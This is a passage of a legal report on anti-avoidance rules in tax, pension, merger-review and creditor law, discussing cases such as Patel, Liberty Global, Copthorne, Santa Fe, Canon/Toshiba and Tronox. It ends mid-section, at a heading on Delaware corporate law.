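Under the 2010 law, a taxpayer who loses a benefit because the transaction lacked economic substance also owes a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. The Patels' returns listed deductions without explaining the arrangement. Judge Jones repeated an earlier court's view that disclosure must amount to more than "a clue that would intrigue the likes of Sherlock Holmes". For 2014, the IRS first demanded a penalty of $96,884 from the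 Patels at the 20 percent rate, and the 40 percent rate doubles that amount.

National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) describes the 40 percent penalty as one of strict liability, so good faith is no defense. It also stresses that a taxpayer must make the disclosure when filing the return. A company therefore has to choose between alerting the IRS and risking twice the penalty, without knowing whether the IRS will examine its return.

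### When the doctrine is relevant

Section 7701(o) applies only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant". Judges must decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the section. But before Congress enacted it in 2010, judges had applied the doctrine or declined to apply it without first asking whether it was relevant.

In *Patel* the Tax Court held that relevance is a separate requirement that comes before the two-part test. Judge Jones reasoned that the word "relevant" would otherwise add nothing. To decide whether the doctrine was relevant, she looked for earlier decisions about similar transactions and found several involving insurance. The closest concerned a company that had used a Bermuda subsidiary with only $120,000 of capital to reinsure its own risks. This method works well for familiar schemes but less well for new ones.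 But Judge Jones also wrote that courts remain as free to find new uses for the doctrine as they were before 2010.

The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) concerned a newer scheme, which Liberty Global called Project Soy. The 2017 tax law had created a gap by which an American company owed tax on certain profits of a foreign subsidiary only if it still owned the subsidiary on the last day of the year. Liberty Global had a Belgian subsidiary that it could sell to its British parent at a gain of about $2.4 billion. The tax code would treat that gain as a deductible dividend, but only up to the subsidiary's past earnings.

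Liberty Global therefore created earnings in the Belgian subsidiary. In the first three steps, companies within the group issued certificates and debts to one another and changed their tax classification, which gave the subsidiary $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. In the fourth step, Liberty Global sold the subsidiary, three days before the end of 2018. All four steps took four days. The new earnings were enough to cover the entire gain, and they went untaxed because nobody owned the subsidiary on December 31 in a way that made them taxable.

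The company admitted that its first three steps had not changed its economic position or served any substantial non-tax purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, partly because forming companies and choosing their tax classification are basic business decisions, which a 2010 committee report had suggested leaving alone. The majority replied that the statute defines a transaction to include "a series of transactions". It therefore judged Project Soy as a whole, and an ordinary step within it did not protect the rest, since otherwise advisers could avoid the doctrine by including such a step.

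The court easily decided which steps formed the transaction, because Liberty Global had also admitted that it would probably not have taken the first three steps without the sale. This reasoning is close to the mutual-interdependence test. Section 7701(o) treats a series of transactions as a transaction but does not explain how to identify a series, so courts must still rely on the older case law for that.

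The majority found the doctrine relevant because Congress had not intended the benefit, and called the dispute over a separate first requirement "a red herring" in this case. In dissent, Judge Eid thought this gave the government "a blank check". In her view, the doctrine is relevant only if the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive. A "loss" has to be a real loss, and the "reorganization" in *Gregory* had to be a real reorganization, but a company satisfies the tax classification rule just by filling in a form to choose its classification.

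Judge Eid's version would be the most predictable of these, but it would also be the weakest against schemes built entirely from formal choices. Project Soy consisted largely of such choices. The majority's version can reach these schemes, but a company has to guess what a court will later decide Congress intended. The House report on the 2010 law deliberately accepted some of that uncertainty, arguing that a system made only of rules "cannot efficiently prescribe the appropriate outcome of every conceivable transaction".

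Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court* argues that the ruling offers no meaningful guidance and is in tension with *Patel*. When the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case, Judge Eid cited *Patel* in support of her reading, but *Patel* supports it only partly. Both her opinion and *Patel* require a separate decision on whether the doctrine is relevant, but the Tax Court in *Patel* decided this by comparing transactions and did not limit the doctrine to provisions with particular kinds of wording.

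As of December 2026, neither case appears to have gone to a higher court. Later litigants have not always disputed that the doctrine was relevant. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Tax Court upheld penalties totaling 40 percent of the unpaid tax against Curtis Kadau, the owner of a metal-coating business who had also used a small insurance company. According to Federal Tax Procedure, the taxpayers in that case had conceded the doctrine's relevance.

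### Canada's general rule

Canada's Parliament enacted its general anti-avoidance rule in 1988, as section 245 of the Income Tax Act. Courts ask whether the taxpayer obtained a tax benefit, whether the benefit came from an "avoidance transaction", and whether allowing the benefit would abuse the provisions the taxpayer relied on. Until 2024, a transaction that produced a tax benefit was an avoidance transaction unless the taxpayer undertook it primarily for a genuine purpose other than that benefit. If the benefit came from a series of transactions, the second test is met when any one of them was an avoidance transaction.

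Canadian judges took their basic idea of a series from the British cases on preordained steps, but Parliament extended it. Under section 248(10) of the Act, a series also includes any related transaction "completed in contemplation of the series". The Supreme Court of Canada interpreted this phrase in *Copthorne Holdings Ltd. v. Canada* (2011).

The case turned on paid-up capital, which is roughly the amount that shareholders have paid a company for its shares. A company can return that amount to its shareholders without tax, but anything more counts as a dividend. The companies involved belonged to the family of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. In Canadian dollars, the steps were these:

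1. VHHC Investments had paid-up capital of about $96.7 million. It used $67.4 million of that money to buy shares in its subsidiary, VHHC Holdings, so the same $67.4 million counted as paid-up capital in both companies.
2. Holdings lost most of its value, and Investments sold it for a nominal price to another family company, Copthorne.
3. In 1993 the family wanted to merge Copthorne with Holdings. A merger between a parent and its own subsidiary would have canceled the subsidiary's paid-up capital. Copthorne therefore first sold Holdings to its own Dutch parent, which made Copthorne and Holdings sister companies.
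4. The sisters merged at the start of 1994, and the $67.4 million survived.
5. A year later the merged company combined with Investments. The result had paid-up capital of about $164.1 million, in which the original $67.4 million appeared twice.
6. The new company paid about $142 million to its shareholder in Barbados by buying back shares. It treated the whole payment as a return of capital and withheld no tax.

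The tax authority removed the duplicate amount, which turned $58.3 million of the payment into a dividend. It demanded 15 percent tax on that dividend, about $8.7 million.

Copthorne argued that the payment in the last step was unrelated to the 1993 sale. The family had decided on the payment only after the government announced a change to the taxation of foreign investment income in 1994. This would probably have been a good defense under a binding-commitment test. The steps would also have been hard to describe as preordained, since nobody in 1993 knew about the change.

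The court unanimously ruled against Copthorne. Justice Rothstein held that "in contemplation" can be read backward as well as forward, so a later transaction joins an earlier series if the taxpayer carried it out because of the series or in relation to it. The 1993 sale had preserved the paid-up capital, and a share buyback was the kind of transaction that would turn it into a tax saving. He added that a merely possible connection is not enough, and that a long delay or intervening events may count against finding a connection.

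The court also had to find an abuse, because Canadian law does not forbid a transaction just for being part of a tax-driven series. It found that the sale of Holdings to the Dutch company abused the rule that cancels a subsidiary's capital when the subsidiary merges with its parent. The rule was meant to stop shareholders from taking out more money tax-free than they had put in, and the sale avoided the rule's wording while defeating that purpose.

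*Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) applied the general rule to a company that had stayed below a legal threshold. Canadian law restricts the use of a company's past losses after someone acquires control of it, which normally means a majority of the votes. Forbes Medi-Tech, a struggling health-products company, had about $90 million of losses and other unused deductions. It moved its real business into a new company owned by its old shareholders. An investment firm, Matco, then paid Forbes $3 million for debt convertible into most of its shares but only 35 percent of the votes.

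Matco found a new use for the company, which was now almost empty. Under a new name, the company raised $100 million from the public in 2009, invested the money in corporate debt, and used about $65 million of its old deductions to offset the income. The restriction, as written, did not apply because Matco had never held a majority of the votes.

The Supreme Court denied the deductions by seven votes to one. The majority found that the restriction existed to stop unrelated investors from acquiring a company for its losses and using them against another business. Matco's contract had given it much the same power as formal control, partly by limiting what the company could do without its consent. Justice Côté, dissenting, argued that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control based on votes, and that the majority had in effect replaced it with a vague one. Her objection has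 some force, since a taxpayer who stays under 50 percent can no longer be sure of avoiding the restriction. But without a purposive rule behind it, a numerical test would have let Matco buy the tax losses simply by not taking a majority of the votes.

Canada's Parliament strengthened its general anti-avoidance rule in June 2024, with most of the changes applying from the start of that year. A transaction can now be an avoidance transaction if the tax benefit was one of its main purposes. Courts must also treat a significant lack of economic substance as an important sign of abuse. Economic substance still carries less weight than under section 7701(o) of the US tax code, where failing either part of the test is decisive once the doctrine is relevant. A Canadian company may still show that the purpose of the provision it relied on permits what it did.

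The amendments also added a penalty of 25 percent of the tax benefit and gave the tax authority three more years to reassess. A company can avoid both by disclosing the transaction. As in the United States, this encourages companies to reveal arrangements that officials might otherwise never find.

### Evidence on deterrence

There is little direct evidence that general anti-avoidance rules change corporate behavior. The rules usually take effect for every company in a country on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison, and governments often change tax rates or audit practices at about the same time. Companies also have good reason to hide the schemes that matter most.

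Court cases cannot supply the missing evidence, because companies that a rule deters never appear in them. But they show that some taxpayers go ahead despite clear warnings. In 2015 Patel's nephew, a tax lawyer, sent him an article about growing official scrutiny of small insurers, and Patel set up his second small insurer the next year. Liberty Global knew before it completed Project Soy that the Treasury planned to close the gap in the law and could do so retroactively.

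The evidence on enforcement is better. *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman, 2012) compared the taxes that publicly traded American companies paid each year with the IRS's audit rate for companies of their size. When the chance of an audit rose from 19 to 37 percent, companies paid on average almost two percentage points more of their income in tax. The effect is substantial, but the study measured the likelihood of an audit, not the content of the law, so it does not show what section 7701(o) or a rule like Canada's adds.

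A penalty of 20 or 40 percent does little by itself to deter a scheme if officials rarely find it. Suppose a scheme would save a company $10 million, and the company considers only the money. If the IRS succeeds, the company pays the $10 million plus a 40 percent penalty of $4 million. Ignoring interest and fees, the scheme is worth trying unless the company expects to lose more than about 71 percent of the time. With a 20 percent penalty, the figure is about 83 percent. Real companies also consider their reputation and their relationship with the tax authority, which this calculation leaves out.

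Section 355(e) has had a more visible effect, because companies design deals to stay under its 50 percent threshold. In 2016 Lockheed Martin separated its information-technology business and combined it with another company, Leidos. Lockheed's shareholders received about 50.5 percent of the combined company, which kept the new owners' share just under half. This structure, called a reverse Morris Trust, is a common way to transfer a business without tax. The rule thus influences which companies can merge, since the other company usually has to be smaller than the business it is acquiring, but such deals are not evidence that the rule reduces the number of businesses transferred.

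## Rules against evading pension, merger-review and creditor obligations

In tax law, recasting a transaction changes what a company owes the Treasury. Other laws use much the same method to protect retired workers, customers of merging companies, unpaid creditors and local councils.

### Leaving a shared pension plan

In some American industries, including trucking and steel, many employers pay into a single pension plan. An employer that leaves while the plan is short of money has to pay a share of the shortfall, known as withdrawal liability. The appeals court in *Central States v. Georgia-Pacific* (2011) explained that without this charge, every employer would have a reason to leave, and those that stayed would have to cover everyone's pensions until the plan collapsed.

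ERISA, the main federal law on private pensions, extends withdrawal liability beyond the company that employed the workers. It treats businesses under common control, which usually means at least 80 percent common ownership, as one employer. A plan can therefore collect from a parent company when its subsidiary can't pay, unless the parent has already sold the subsidiary or enough of its shares to fall below 80 percent. Section 4212(c), which sets no time limit, is aimed at such sales. If "a principal purpose" of a transaction is to evade or avoid withdrawal liability, courts must determine and collect the liability "without regard to such transaction".

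Companies usually have several reasons for a sale. In the Seventh Circuit's *Santa Fe Pacific Corporation v. Central States* (1994), everyone agreed that Santa Fe had good reasons to get rid of its trucking subsidiary, which had been losing money since deregulation. It could sell the trucks and terminals and close the business, or sell the shares to a buyer who would keep it running. Its advisers expected the asset sale to bring in more money, but closing the business would trigger withdrawal liability, which managers estimated at anywhere from several million dollars to more than $11 million. Santa Fe sold the shares in 1984. The buyer went broke a year later, and the pension plan demanded $7.6 million from Santa Fe.

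An arbitrator found three times that avoiding this liability had not been a principal purpose of the sale. Chief Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, held that the arbitrator should have asked why Santa Fe sold shares instead of assets, but had mostly addressed why it wanted to be rid of the business, which didn't matter. Posner reasoned that a purpose is principal if the sale would not have happened without it, that a sale can have more than one principal purpose, and that a wish to avoid the liability is harmless only if it is minor.

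Santa Fe's own papers made the answer fairly clear. Its president had written that a buyer might take over much of the pension liability, and a lawyer's notes of one meeting recorded "desperation moves", including a sale to "someone in trouble". The president testified that he had worried about the effect of mass dismissals on morale, but no planning document mentioned this, and the subsidiary had already dismissed almost half its workers. Under *Santa Fe*, a company with an excellent reason for a separation can still be liable because of the form it chose.

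### When there is nothing to restore

Ignoring a transaction helps a pension plan only if the company would have been liable without that transaction. In the First Circuit case *Sun Capital Partners III, LP v. New England Teamsters* (2013), two private-equity funds under the same management bought a company, Scott Brass. One of them, Sun Fund IV, had signed a letter of intent to buy the whole company, but the funds then agreed to split ownership 70 to 30 so that neither reached 80 percent. Their representative testified that avoiding pension liability was a principal purpose of the split, and an email gave the same reason. Scott Brass later left its pension plan, owing $4.5 million.

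Despite this evidence, the plan lost its claim under section 4212(c). The judges read "without regard to" as telling them only to erase the offending transaction. The funds had made the split official in December 2006, and Scott Brass did not sign a purchase agreement until February 2007, so erasing the split left the funds with no connection to Scott Brass. To make Fund IV liable, the court would have had to imagine it buying the whole company, which had never happened and probably never would have. The letter of intent did not help the plan because it was non-binding by its own terms. The court thus applied to pensions the same bar on invented steps that had protected Esmark.

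The plan also argued that the two funds were in effect partners who together owned the whole company. Holland & Knight's *Private Investment Funds Not Liable for Portfolio Company's Pension Withdrawal Liability* (2019) reports that the First Circuit eventually rejected this argument too, so the funds owed nothing.

Renco, an investment holding company, did worse because it already owned enough of the business to be liable. It had bought the business, a steel company, in March 2011, and by the end of that year the company urgently needed cash. In January 2012 the investment firm Cerberus lent the company $125 million in return for a possible 49 percent stake. Cerberus was originally going to receive warrants to buy that stake later, but at the last minute Renco insisted on giving it half the stake directly, which reduced Renco's ownership to below 80 percent. The steel company filed for bankruptcy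 on May 31.

According to the National Law Review's *Third Circuit Upholds Withdrawal Liability Arbitral Award* (2021), Renco's own lawyer had said the only purpose of the direct transfer was a clean exit from the steel company's control group. An arbitrator ignored the transfer and awarded the pension plan $78 million. The Third Circuit upheld the lower court's orders in full in *Steelworkers Pension Trust v. The Renco Group Inc* (2021).

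The Sun funds and Renco both kept their ownership below 80 percent on purpose, and both left evidence of that intent. The outcomes differed because the Sun funds divided the ownership before they bought the company, while Renco gave up part of a stake it already had. Owners who plan early therefore have an advantage, and employers' lawyers have noticed this. Fask (2016) points out that an employer may be able to structure a deal so that ignoring the deal would not create withdrawal liability.

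Courts can also look at several steps together. ERISA generally excuses an employer from withdrawal liability if it sells its assets to a buyer who keeps contributing to the plan, and Georgia-Pacific relied on this rule when it sold its building-products division. Haynes Boone's *Employer Exempt from Withdrawal Liability* notes that the court in that case warned that if an employer leaves a plan in stages and the sale is only the last of them, a court may assess all the stages together.

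### The five-year rule for a company's own plan

If a pension plan sponsored by a single company ends without enough money, a federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, pays benefits up to legal limits and can seek the shortfall from the sponsor and its controlled group. Section 4069 of ERISA (*29 USC 1369*) extends this liability to anyone who entered into a transaction with a principal purpose of evading it, if the transaction took effect within five years before the plan ended.

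Section 4069 provides a different remedy from section 4212(c). It makes the evader liable "as if" it were still a sponsor on the day the plan ended, rather than requiring a court to disregard the sale and work out who would then have owned what. The companies in the evader's controlled group on that day are also liable, including any that joined after the sale.

A second part of the section covers reorganizations. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 29, §1369*, a new company counts as the original one if only its identity, form or location has changed. The same applies to a parent that absorbs a liquidated subsidiary, and to the successors of a company that merges or divides. This part is useful because it requires no proof of purpose, so a sponsor that splits in two for good reasons still passes its pension liability to its successors.

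A parent could wait out the five-year limit by selling a failing business with enough cash to keep its pension plan going for five years and a day. Osler's *Boomerangs and the PBGC* describes section 4069 as rarely applied. But the insurer used it against Renco over the same transfer of shares, and overcame what Osler calls a big hurdle in that case.

### Mergers that need advance notice

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, or HSR Act, requires companies to report large acquisitions to the two federal antitrust agencies and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing them. Torys (2026) gives the basic size threshold as $133.9 million from February 2026. The wait gives the agencies a chance to stop a harmful merger while the companies are still separate.

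The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90* (2010) requires the agencies to disregard any transaction or device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In one example, the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer under five $12 million contracts, completed on five successive days. Each sale is too small to report, but the rule treats them as one $60 million sale, which was over the reporting threshold at the time. Federal rules on foreign investment contain a nearly identical provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance*. In its example, a foreign company gives an American the money to buy a business on the company's behalf.

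The agencies have not often used Rule 801.90. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes 1980s cases in which investors wanted to build up stakes in a company without alerting it. They had an investment bank buy some of the shares under an agreement that the investors could acquire them later. The government argued that the bank was only the investors' agent. The investors settled, and one of them, Donald Trump, paid $750,000.

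The British construction company Beazer tried a more elaborate version in 1987. It bought $14.8 million of shares in an American company, Koppers, just under the $15 million reporting threshold. A new partnership between Beazer and two financial institutions then bought more Koppers shares. No partner held half of the partnership, so under the rules nobody controlled it, and it was too new to have a balance sheet that would make it large enough to report. Beazer later acquired the institutions' shares on terms agreed in advance. It paid a penalty of $760,000.

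### Canon and Toshiba

In 2015 Toshiba admitted that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its accounts, it decided to sell its medical-equipment subsidiary, Toshiba Medical, and needed to record the proceeds by March 31, 2016. By early March it had chosen Canon as the buyer, but it no longer had time to file for merger review and wait for clearance.

The Justice Department's *Complaint for Civil Penalties* (2019) sets out what the companies did instead. On March 8 their lawyers had a shell company, MS Holding, set up with about $300 of capital. On March 15 Toshiba divided the rights in its subsidiary, Toshiba Medical, into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share, and options to acquire nearly 135 million ordinary shares. Two days later MS Holding bought all the voting shares for about $900, and Canon paid $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options, which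 it could exercise for about one dollar in total. Canon exercised the options in December, after the antitrust authorities cleared the deal, and Toshiba Medical then bought out MS Holding at a fixed price.

On paper, neither purchase in March had to be reported, since Canon had bought no votes and MS Holding had paid almost nothing. But the Justice Department argued that Canon had really become the owner on March 17. Canon would gain or lose from any change in the subsidiary's value, and it could not get its money back even if the authorities blocked the deal. MS Holding would receive the same small sum whatever happened. It took no part in running the business, and Canon had helped to choose the people in charge of it. On the day of the sale, Canon announced an agreement "to make TMSC [Toshiba Medical Systems Corporation] a Canon subsidiary".

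Toshiba's need for money was real, and some lawyers thought a legitimate reason for the overall structure should be a defense. The FTC's staff disagreed. They asked whether the benefit that motivated the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Here it did, because Toshiba could record the money in time only by not waiting for review. The staff would not have objected if the companies had chosen a structure for an unrelated tax saving and, as a side effect, no filing had been required. Like Posner in *Santa Fe*, they asked why the deal took the form it did.

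The complaint sought at least $6.36 million from each company, which is $40,000 a day for the 159 days from March 17 to August 22, 2016. The companies settled for $2.5 million each and agreed to run compliance programs (Federal Trade Commission, 2019). European authorities fined Canon over the same deal, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Alleged "Transactional Device" For Avoiding Merger Filings* (2019). The American penalties together came to less than 0.1% of the purchase price, a small cost for saving several months when a company is trying to rescue its accounts.

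The penalty also came more than three years after the sale, too late to give the agencies back the chance they had missed. The FTC's staff pointed out that if the deal had turned out to be illegal, they would have had no effective way to block it, because Toshiba had already been paid and had left. A warning before closing is therefore more useful, and in November 2025 the FTC sent one to Novo Nordisk, a drug company bidding for the obesity-drug developer Metsera. According to White & Case's *Superior Until It Was Not*, Novo offered about $9.1 billion in two steps, with about $6.5 billion due at signing, before any antitrust clearance. Bloomberg Law's *Novo Nordisk's Bid for Metsera Draws Attention of FTC Staff* (2025) reports the agency's view that completing the deal without first filing would violate the Act. Pfizer, which already had clearance, eventually bought Metsera.

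### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

FTC staff accept that deliberately avoiding merger review violates Rule 801.90 only if the deal is reportable in substance. An investor who stops just below the threshold to avoid filing does not violate the rule, because the purchase is below the threshold in substance too.

This limit matters for a $20 billion deal that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced with the chip company Groq in December 2025. Nvidia took a nonexclusive license to Groq's technology and hired its founder, president and core engineers. Groq continued as an independent company with a cloud business. The FTC's merger-filing office has long held that a nonexclusive license is not an asset under the rules, and hiring people is not an acquisition, so Nvidia did not file.

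In March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia's deal with Groq might be a way to avoid merger review. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that the agency was examining whether such deals were "an attempt to get around" that review, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the Justice Department was looking into the same question. 许, in *规避反垄断审查？*, cites a New York Times account that the department had reached no conclusion, and that it could seek a fine but probably would not try to undo the deal.

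HSF Kramer argues that Rule 801.90 should not apply because nobody acted as a hidden agent, the structure did not change after a clearance, and no later step completed a purchase. Groq could still license its technology to others. Judged against past cases, the argument is persuasive, because combining the license with the hiring does not produce a reportable acquisition if neither part counts toward one. It is weaker if Groq can no longer compete without its engineers, since Nvidia would then have most of what a buyer of the company would get. HSF Kramer accepts that a license may be exclusive in fact if the licensor then dissolves.

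### Linked transfers that leave creditors unpaid

Creditors rely on fraudulent-transfer law, an older body of rules that lets them recover property a debtor has moved out of their reach. They can challenge a transfer if the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud them. Regardless of intent, they can also challenge it if the debtor received too little in return and was insolvent or kept too little capital to carry on. State law generally gives them four years, and the federal Bankruptcy Code has its own two-year period. These rules apply even in places such as Delaware, where company law usually respects the form the parties chose.

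Suppose a printing firm owes its suppliers $2 million and owns a building worth $1 million. A bank lends it $1 million and takes a mortgage on the building. The next day the firm gives the $1 million to its owner. The mortgage looks fair by itself, because the firm received full value for it. Taken together, the two steps leave the firm with a mortgaged building and none of the loan money.

In *United States v. Tabor Court Realty* (1986), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit treated a loan and the onward payment of its proceeds as one transaction. A group of Pennsylvania coal companies had mortgaged their property to borrow money for a buyout. Much of the loan went straight to the buyer, which used it to pay the group's former shareholders. The lender argued that it had paid fair value for its mortgages, but it had known where the money was going. The court held that the mortgages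 were open to challenge.

The Second Circuit set two conditions for this in *HBE Leasing v. Frank* (1995). First, the debtor must have passed on what it received without a fair return, or with intent to defraud its creditors. Second, the party whose transaction the creditors want to cancel must have had actual or constructive knowledge of the whole scheme. Constructive knowledge covers someone who saw clear warning signs and did not ask about them. The printing firm's bank would keep its mortgage if it believed the loan was for new presses, but could lose the mortgage if the owner had told it about the plan.

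The tax doctrine has no general requirement of knowledge, as King's case showed. Knowledge matters more in creditor law because the remedy takes property from someone who may have paid for it honestly.

### Tronox and Kerr-McGee

The closest precedent for a staged reorganization that sheds a public duty is *Tronox v. Kerr-McGee*, which a federal bankruptcy court in New York decided in December 2013. Kerr-McGee was an Oklahoma energy company with a valuable oil and gas business and a smaller one that made titanium dioxide, a white pigment. It also had liabilities from activities it had mostly abandoned, including mining uranium on Navajo land, treating wood with creosote, processing radioactive thorium near Chicago, and making rocket-fuel chemicals in Nevada. Cleaning up the pollution would take decades, and the liabilities made the company harder to sell or merge.

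In 2002, Kerr-McGee began to separate its oil and gas business from its liabilities. It created a new parent company and moved the oil and gas business into other subsidiaries of that parent. The old company kept the pigment business and the liabilities. Outsiders saw little change because everything still belonged to one group.

In the second stage, in 2005, the group considered selling the pigment business but decided to separate it as a public company, Tronox. The group sold some of the shares to the public that November and distributed the rest to Kerr-McGee's shareholders in March 2006. Tronox inherited the old liabilities along with the pigment business. It also borrowed heavily, and most of that money went to Kerr-McGee, along with the proceeds of the share sale. Tronox started with about $40 million in cash and a limited promise from Kerr-McGee to help with cleanup costs.

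Less than three months after the separation, the oil company Anadarko offered about $16.4 billion for what remained of Kerr-McGee, and it completed the purchase in August 2006. Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009, and its estate sued the Kerr-McGee companies for the value of the oil and gas business. The United States, which had large claims for cleanup costs, supported the suit.

The first transfers took place about six years before the bankruptcy, and the applicable state law covered only the previous four years, so the Kerr-McGee companies argued that the claim was too late. Judge Allan Gropper disagreed because he saw the 2002 transfers and the later separation as parts of a single scheme. The creditors lost access to the oil and gas business for good only when Tronox left the group. If he had judged each step separately, the most valuable transfers might have been too old to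 challenge because the company had waited long enough between the two stages.

Kerr-McGee also said it had an ordinary business reason, since investors often prefer companies that concentrate on one industry. The judge accepted that this could justify separating oil from pigment, but not leaving almost all the old liabilities with the weaker company. He found that Kerr-McGee had acted with intent to hinder or delay its creditors. He didn't need to find that anyone wished them harm, because hindering or delaying them was an obvious consequence of the plan. He also found that the old company had not received reasonably equivalent value and that the transactions had left it insolvent.

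Gropper put the damages between about $5.15 billion and $14.17 billion. The range was wide because defendants who pay back a fraudulent transfer can then file their own claim in the bankruptcy, and the parties disagreed about how much to deduct for it. In April 2014 Anadarko agreed to pay $5.15 billion plus interest, in a settlement that took effect in January 2015. About $4.4 billion went to environmental cleanup and related claims.

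Anadarko paid, even though it had not designed the separation, because it had bought the companies that received the oil and gas business and took on their obligations. A buyer that might inherit such a claim has good reason to investigate earlier reorganizations before agreeing on a price.

*Tronox* is less helpful for duties that are not debts. Tronox's creditors had claims for polluted land and injuries to neighbors, which a court could value in dollars. A duty to test a product or publish a safety plan may not create a claim of this kind until someone is hurt or a regulator imposes a fine. Even in *Tronox*, the creditors received the money about twelve years after the first transfers, and they might have had no case if the new company had been properly funded.

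### Leasing empty buildings to shell companies

Owners of commercial property in England generally owe a local tax called business rates even when a building is empty. The law defines the owner as the person entitled to possession. In *Hurstwood Properties v Rossendale* (2021), property companies had leased empty buildings to newly created companies with no assets or business. Each new company had the right to possession, so on paper it owed the rates, but it could not pay them. Some of these companies were later dissolved, and others went into voluntary liquidation, which exempted them from the tax.

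The UK Supreme Court accepted that the leases were genuine and gave the tenants a legal right to possession. It also refused to ignore the companies' separate legal existence. But Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt, in a joint judgment, applied the purposive approach developed from *Ramsay*. Parliament taxed empty buildings partly to encourage owners to bring them back into use, so it must have meant to tax someone who could decide whether anyone occupied them. A shell tenant without that power in practice was not the owner for this purpose, and the landlord still owed the rates. The court was deciding whether the councils' claims could proceed on assumed facts, so the councils still had to prove what had happened.

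The court decided the case by interpreting the words that said who had to pay, so the council did not need an anti-avoidance clause or a presumption window. This method leaves the lease in place for every other purpose, so it is less disruptive than undoing a transaction. But it depends on how a legislature has defined the person who owes the duty. The court could give "entitled to possession" a practical meaning, whereas a threshold based on revenue or share ownership leaves judges less room for interpretation.

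### How the rules differ

| Rule | Duty it protects | Trigger | Purpose standard | Period | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERISA section 4212(c) | Paying a share of the shortfall when leaving a joint pension plan | A transaction that would avoid this liability | Avoidance is a principal purpose | None stated | Courts ignore the transaction |
| ERISA section 4069 | Covering the shortfall when a company's own plan ends | A transaction, followed by the end of the plan | Evasion is a principal purpose | Five years before the plan ends | Liability as if still a sponsor |
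| Rule 801.90 | Reporting a large acquisition and waiting | A device that avoids or delays a filing | The structure's benefit comes from avoiding or delaying it | None stated | The Act applies to the substance, with daily penalties |
| Fraudulent-transfer law | Paying creditors | A transfer, or linked transfers, that put assets out of reach | Intent to hinder, delay or defraud, or else no purpose test if value and finances were inadequate | Usually four years under state law, two under the Bankruptcy Code | Return of the property or its value |
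| *Hurstwood* | Paying rates on an empty building | A lease to a shell tenant with no real control | Purpose of the statute, applied to the facts of the lease | None fixed | The landlord still owes the rates |

Rules that depend on a company's purpose are hard to enforce without good evidence of that purpose. Santa Fe, the Sun funds and Renco all revealed theirs in documents or through their representatives, but later companies can be more careful. Fask advises employers to consider claiming attorney-client privilege over the reasons for a deal. In a case involving the paint company Sherwin-Williams, reproduced on vLex, the court suggested that the difficulty of proving intent was why a pension fund had not tried to use section 4212(c).

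Creditors can avoid this problem by relying on what the debtor gave up, what it received and whether it could still pay its debts. Accounts and valuations can show this even if every email about the plan has disappeared. But creditors can also use this approach against honest owners who misjudged how much money a new company would need, which is one reason the law protects people who dealt with the debtor in good faith and paid fair value.

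## Why corporate and contract law often respect the form chosen

Tax judges, pension plans and antitrust agencies can all disregard the steps a company took. But in ordinary corporate and contract disputes, judges usually start by assuming that a company may choose any route the law offers and that only the rules of that route apply. Many of the leading decisions come from Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated.

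### Independent legal significance

Delaware courts apply a principle called independent legal significance. If a company follows one section of the corporate statute, a court does not judge the transaction by the rules of another section that would have produced the same result.

In *Hariton v. Arco Electronics, Inc.*, Chief Justice Southerland (1963) applied the principle to a deal between two electronics companies. In October 1961 Arco agreed to sell all its assets to Loral for 283,000 Loral shares, then dissolve and distribute those shares to its own shareholders. Loral would end up with Arco's business and Arco's shareholders would own part of Loral, as if Arco had merged into Loral. Delaware's merger statute gave shareholders who objected a right of appraisal, in which a court sets a fair value for their shares and the company pays it in cash, but the statute on asset sales gave them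 no such right. Everyone who voted, about 80 percent of the shareholders, approved the plan. Martin Hariton, who had not voted, sued to stop it, arguing that it was in effect a merger.

Southerland agreed that the result was the same but ruled for Arco. The two statutes were "of equal dignity", he wrote, and a company could use either. Delaware courts already let companies use a merger to cancel unpaid dividends that a charter amendment could not cancel. Hariton had also conceded that the sale and the dissolution would have been lawful if Arco had arranged them separately. Southerland thought that treating them differently because they belonged to one plan would "create uncertainty in the law and invite litigation".

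Tax courts routinely draw that distinction. Arco's steps would probably have met even their strictest test, since a single agreement committed the company to all the steps. Unlike the judges in *Gregory*, Southerland treated the sections of the statute as options, any of which a company could use.

Under this principle, a court can refuse to apply the merger statute to a company that used the asset-sale statute, as Hariton wanted, and still add up several steps to see whether they meet the conditions of the statute the company did use. For example, Delaware requires a shareholder vote before a company sells all or substantially all of its assets, and a company might try to avoid the vote by selling them a few at a time. *Liberty Media Corporation v. The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company* (2011), a note by the law firm Morris James, gives the short answer that a court will not combine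 the sales if each has its own business justification, though the firm calls this "probably too simplistic".

### A merger that assigned nothing

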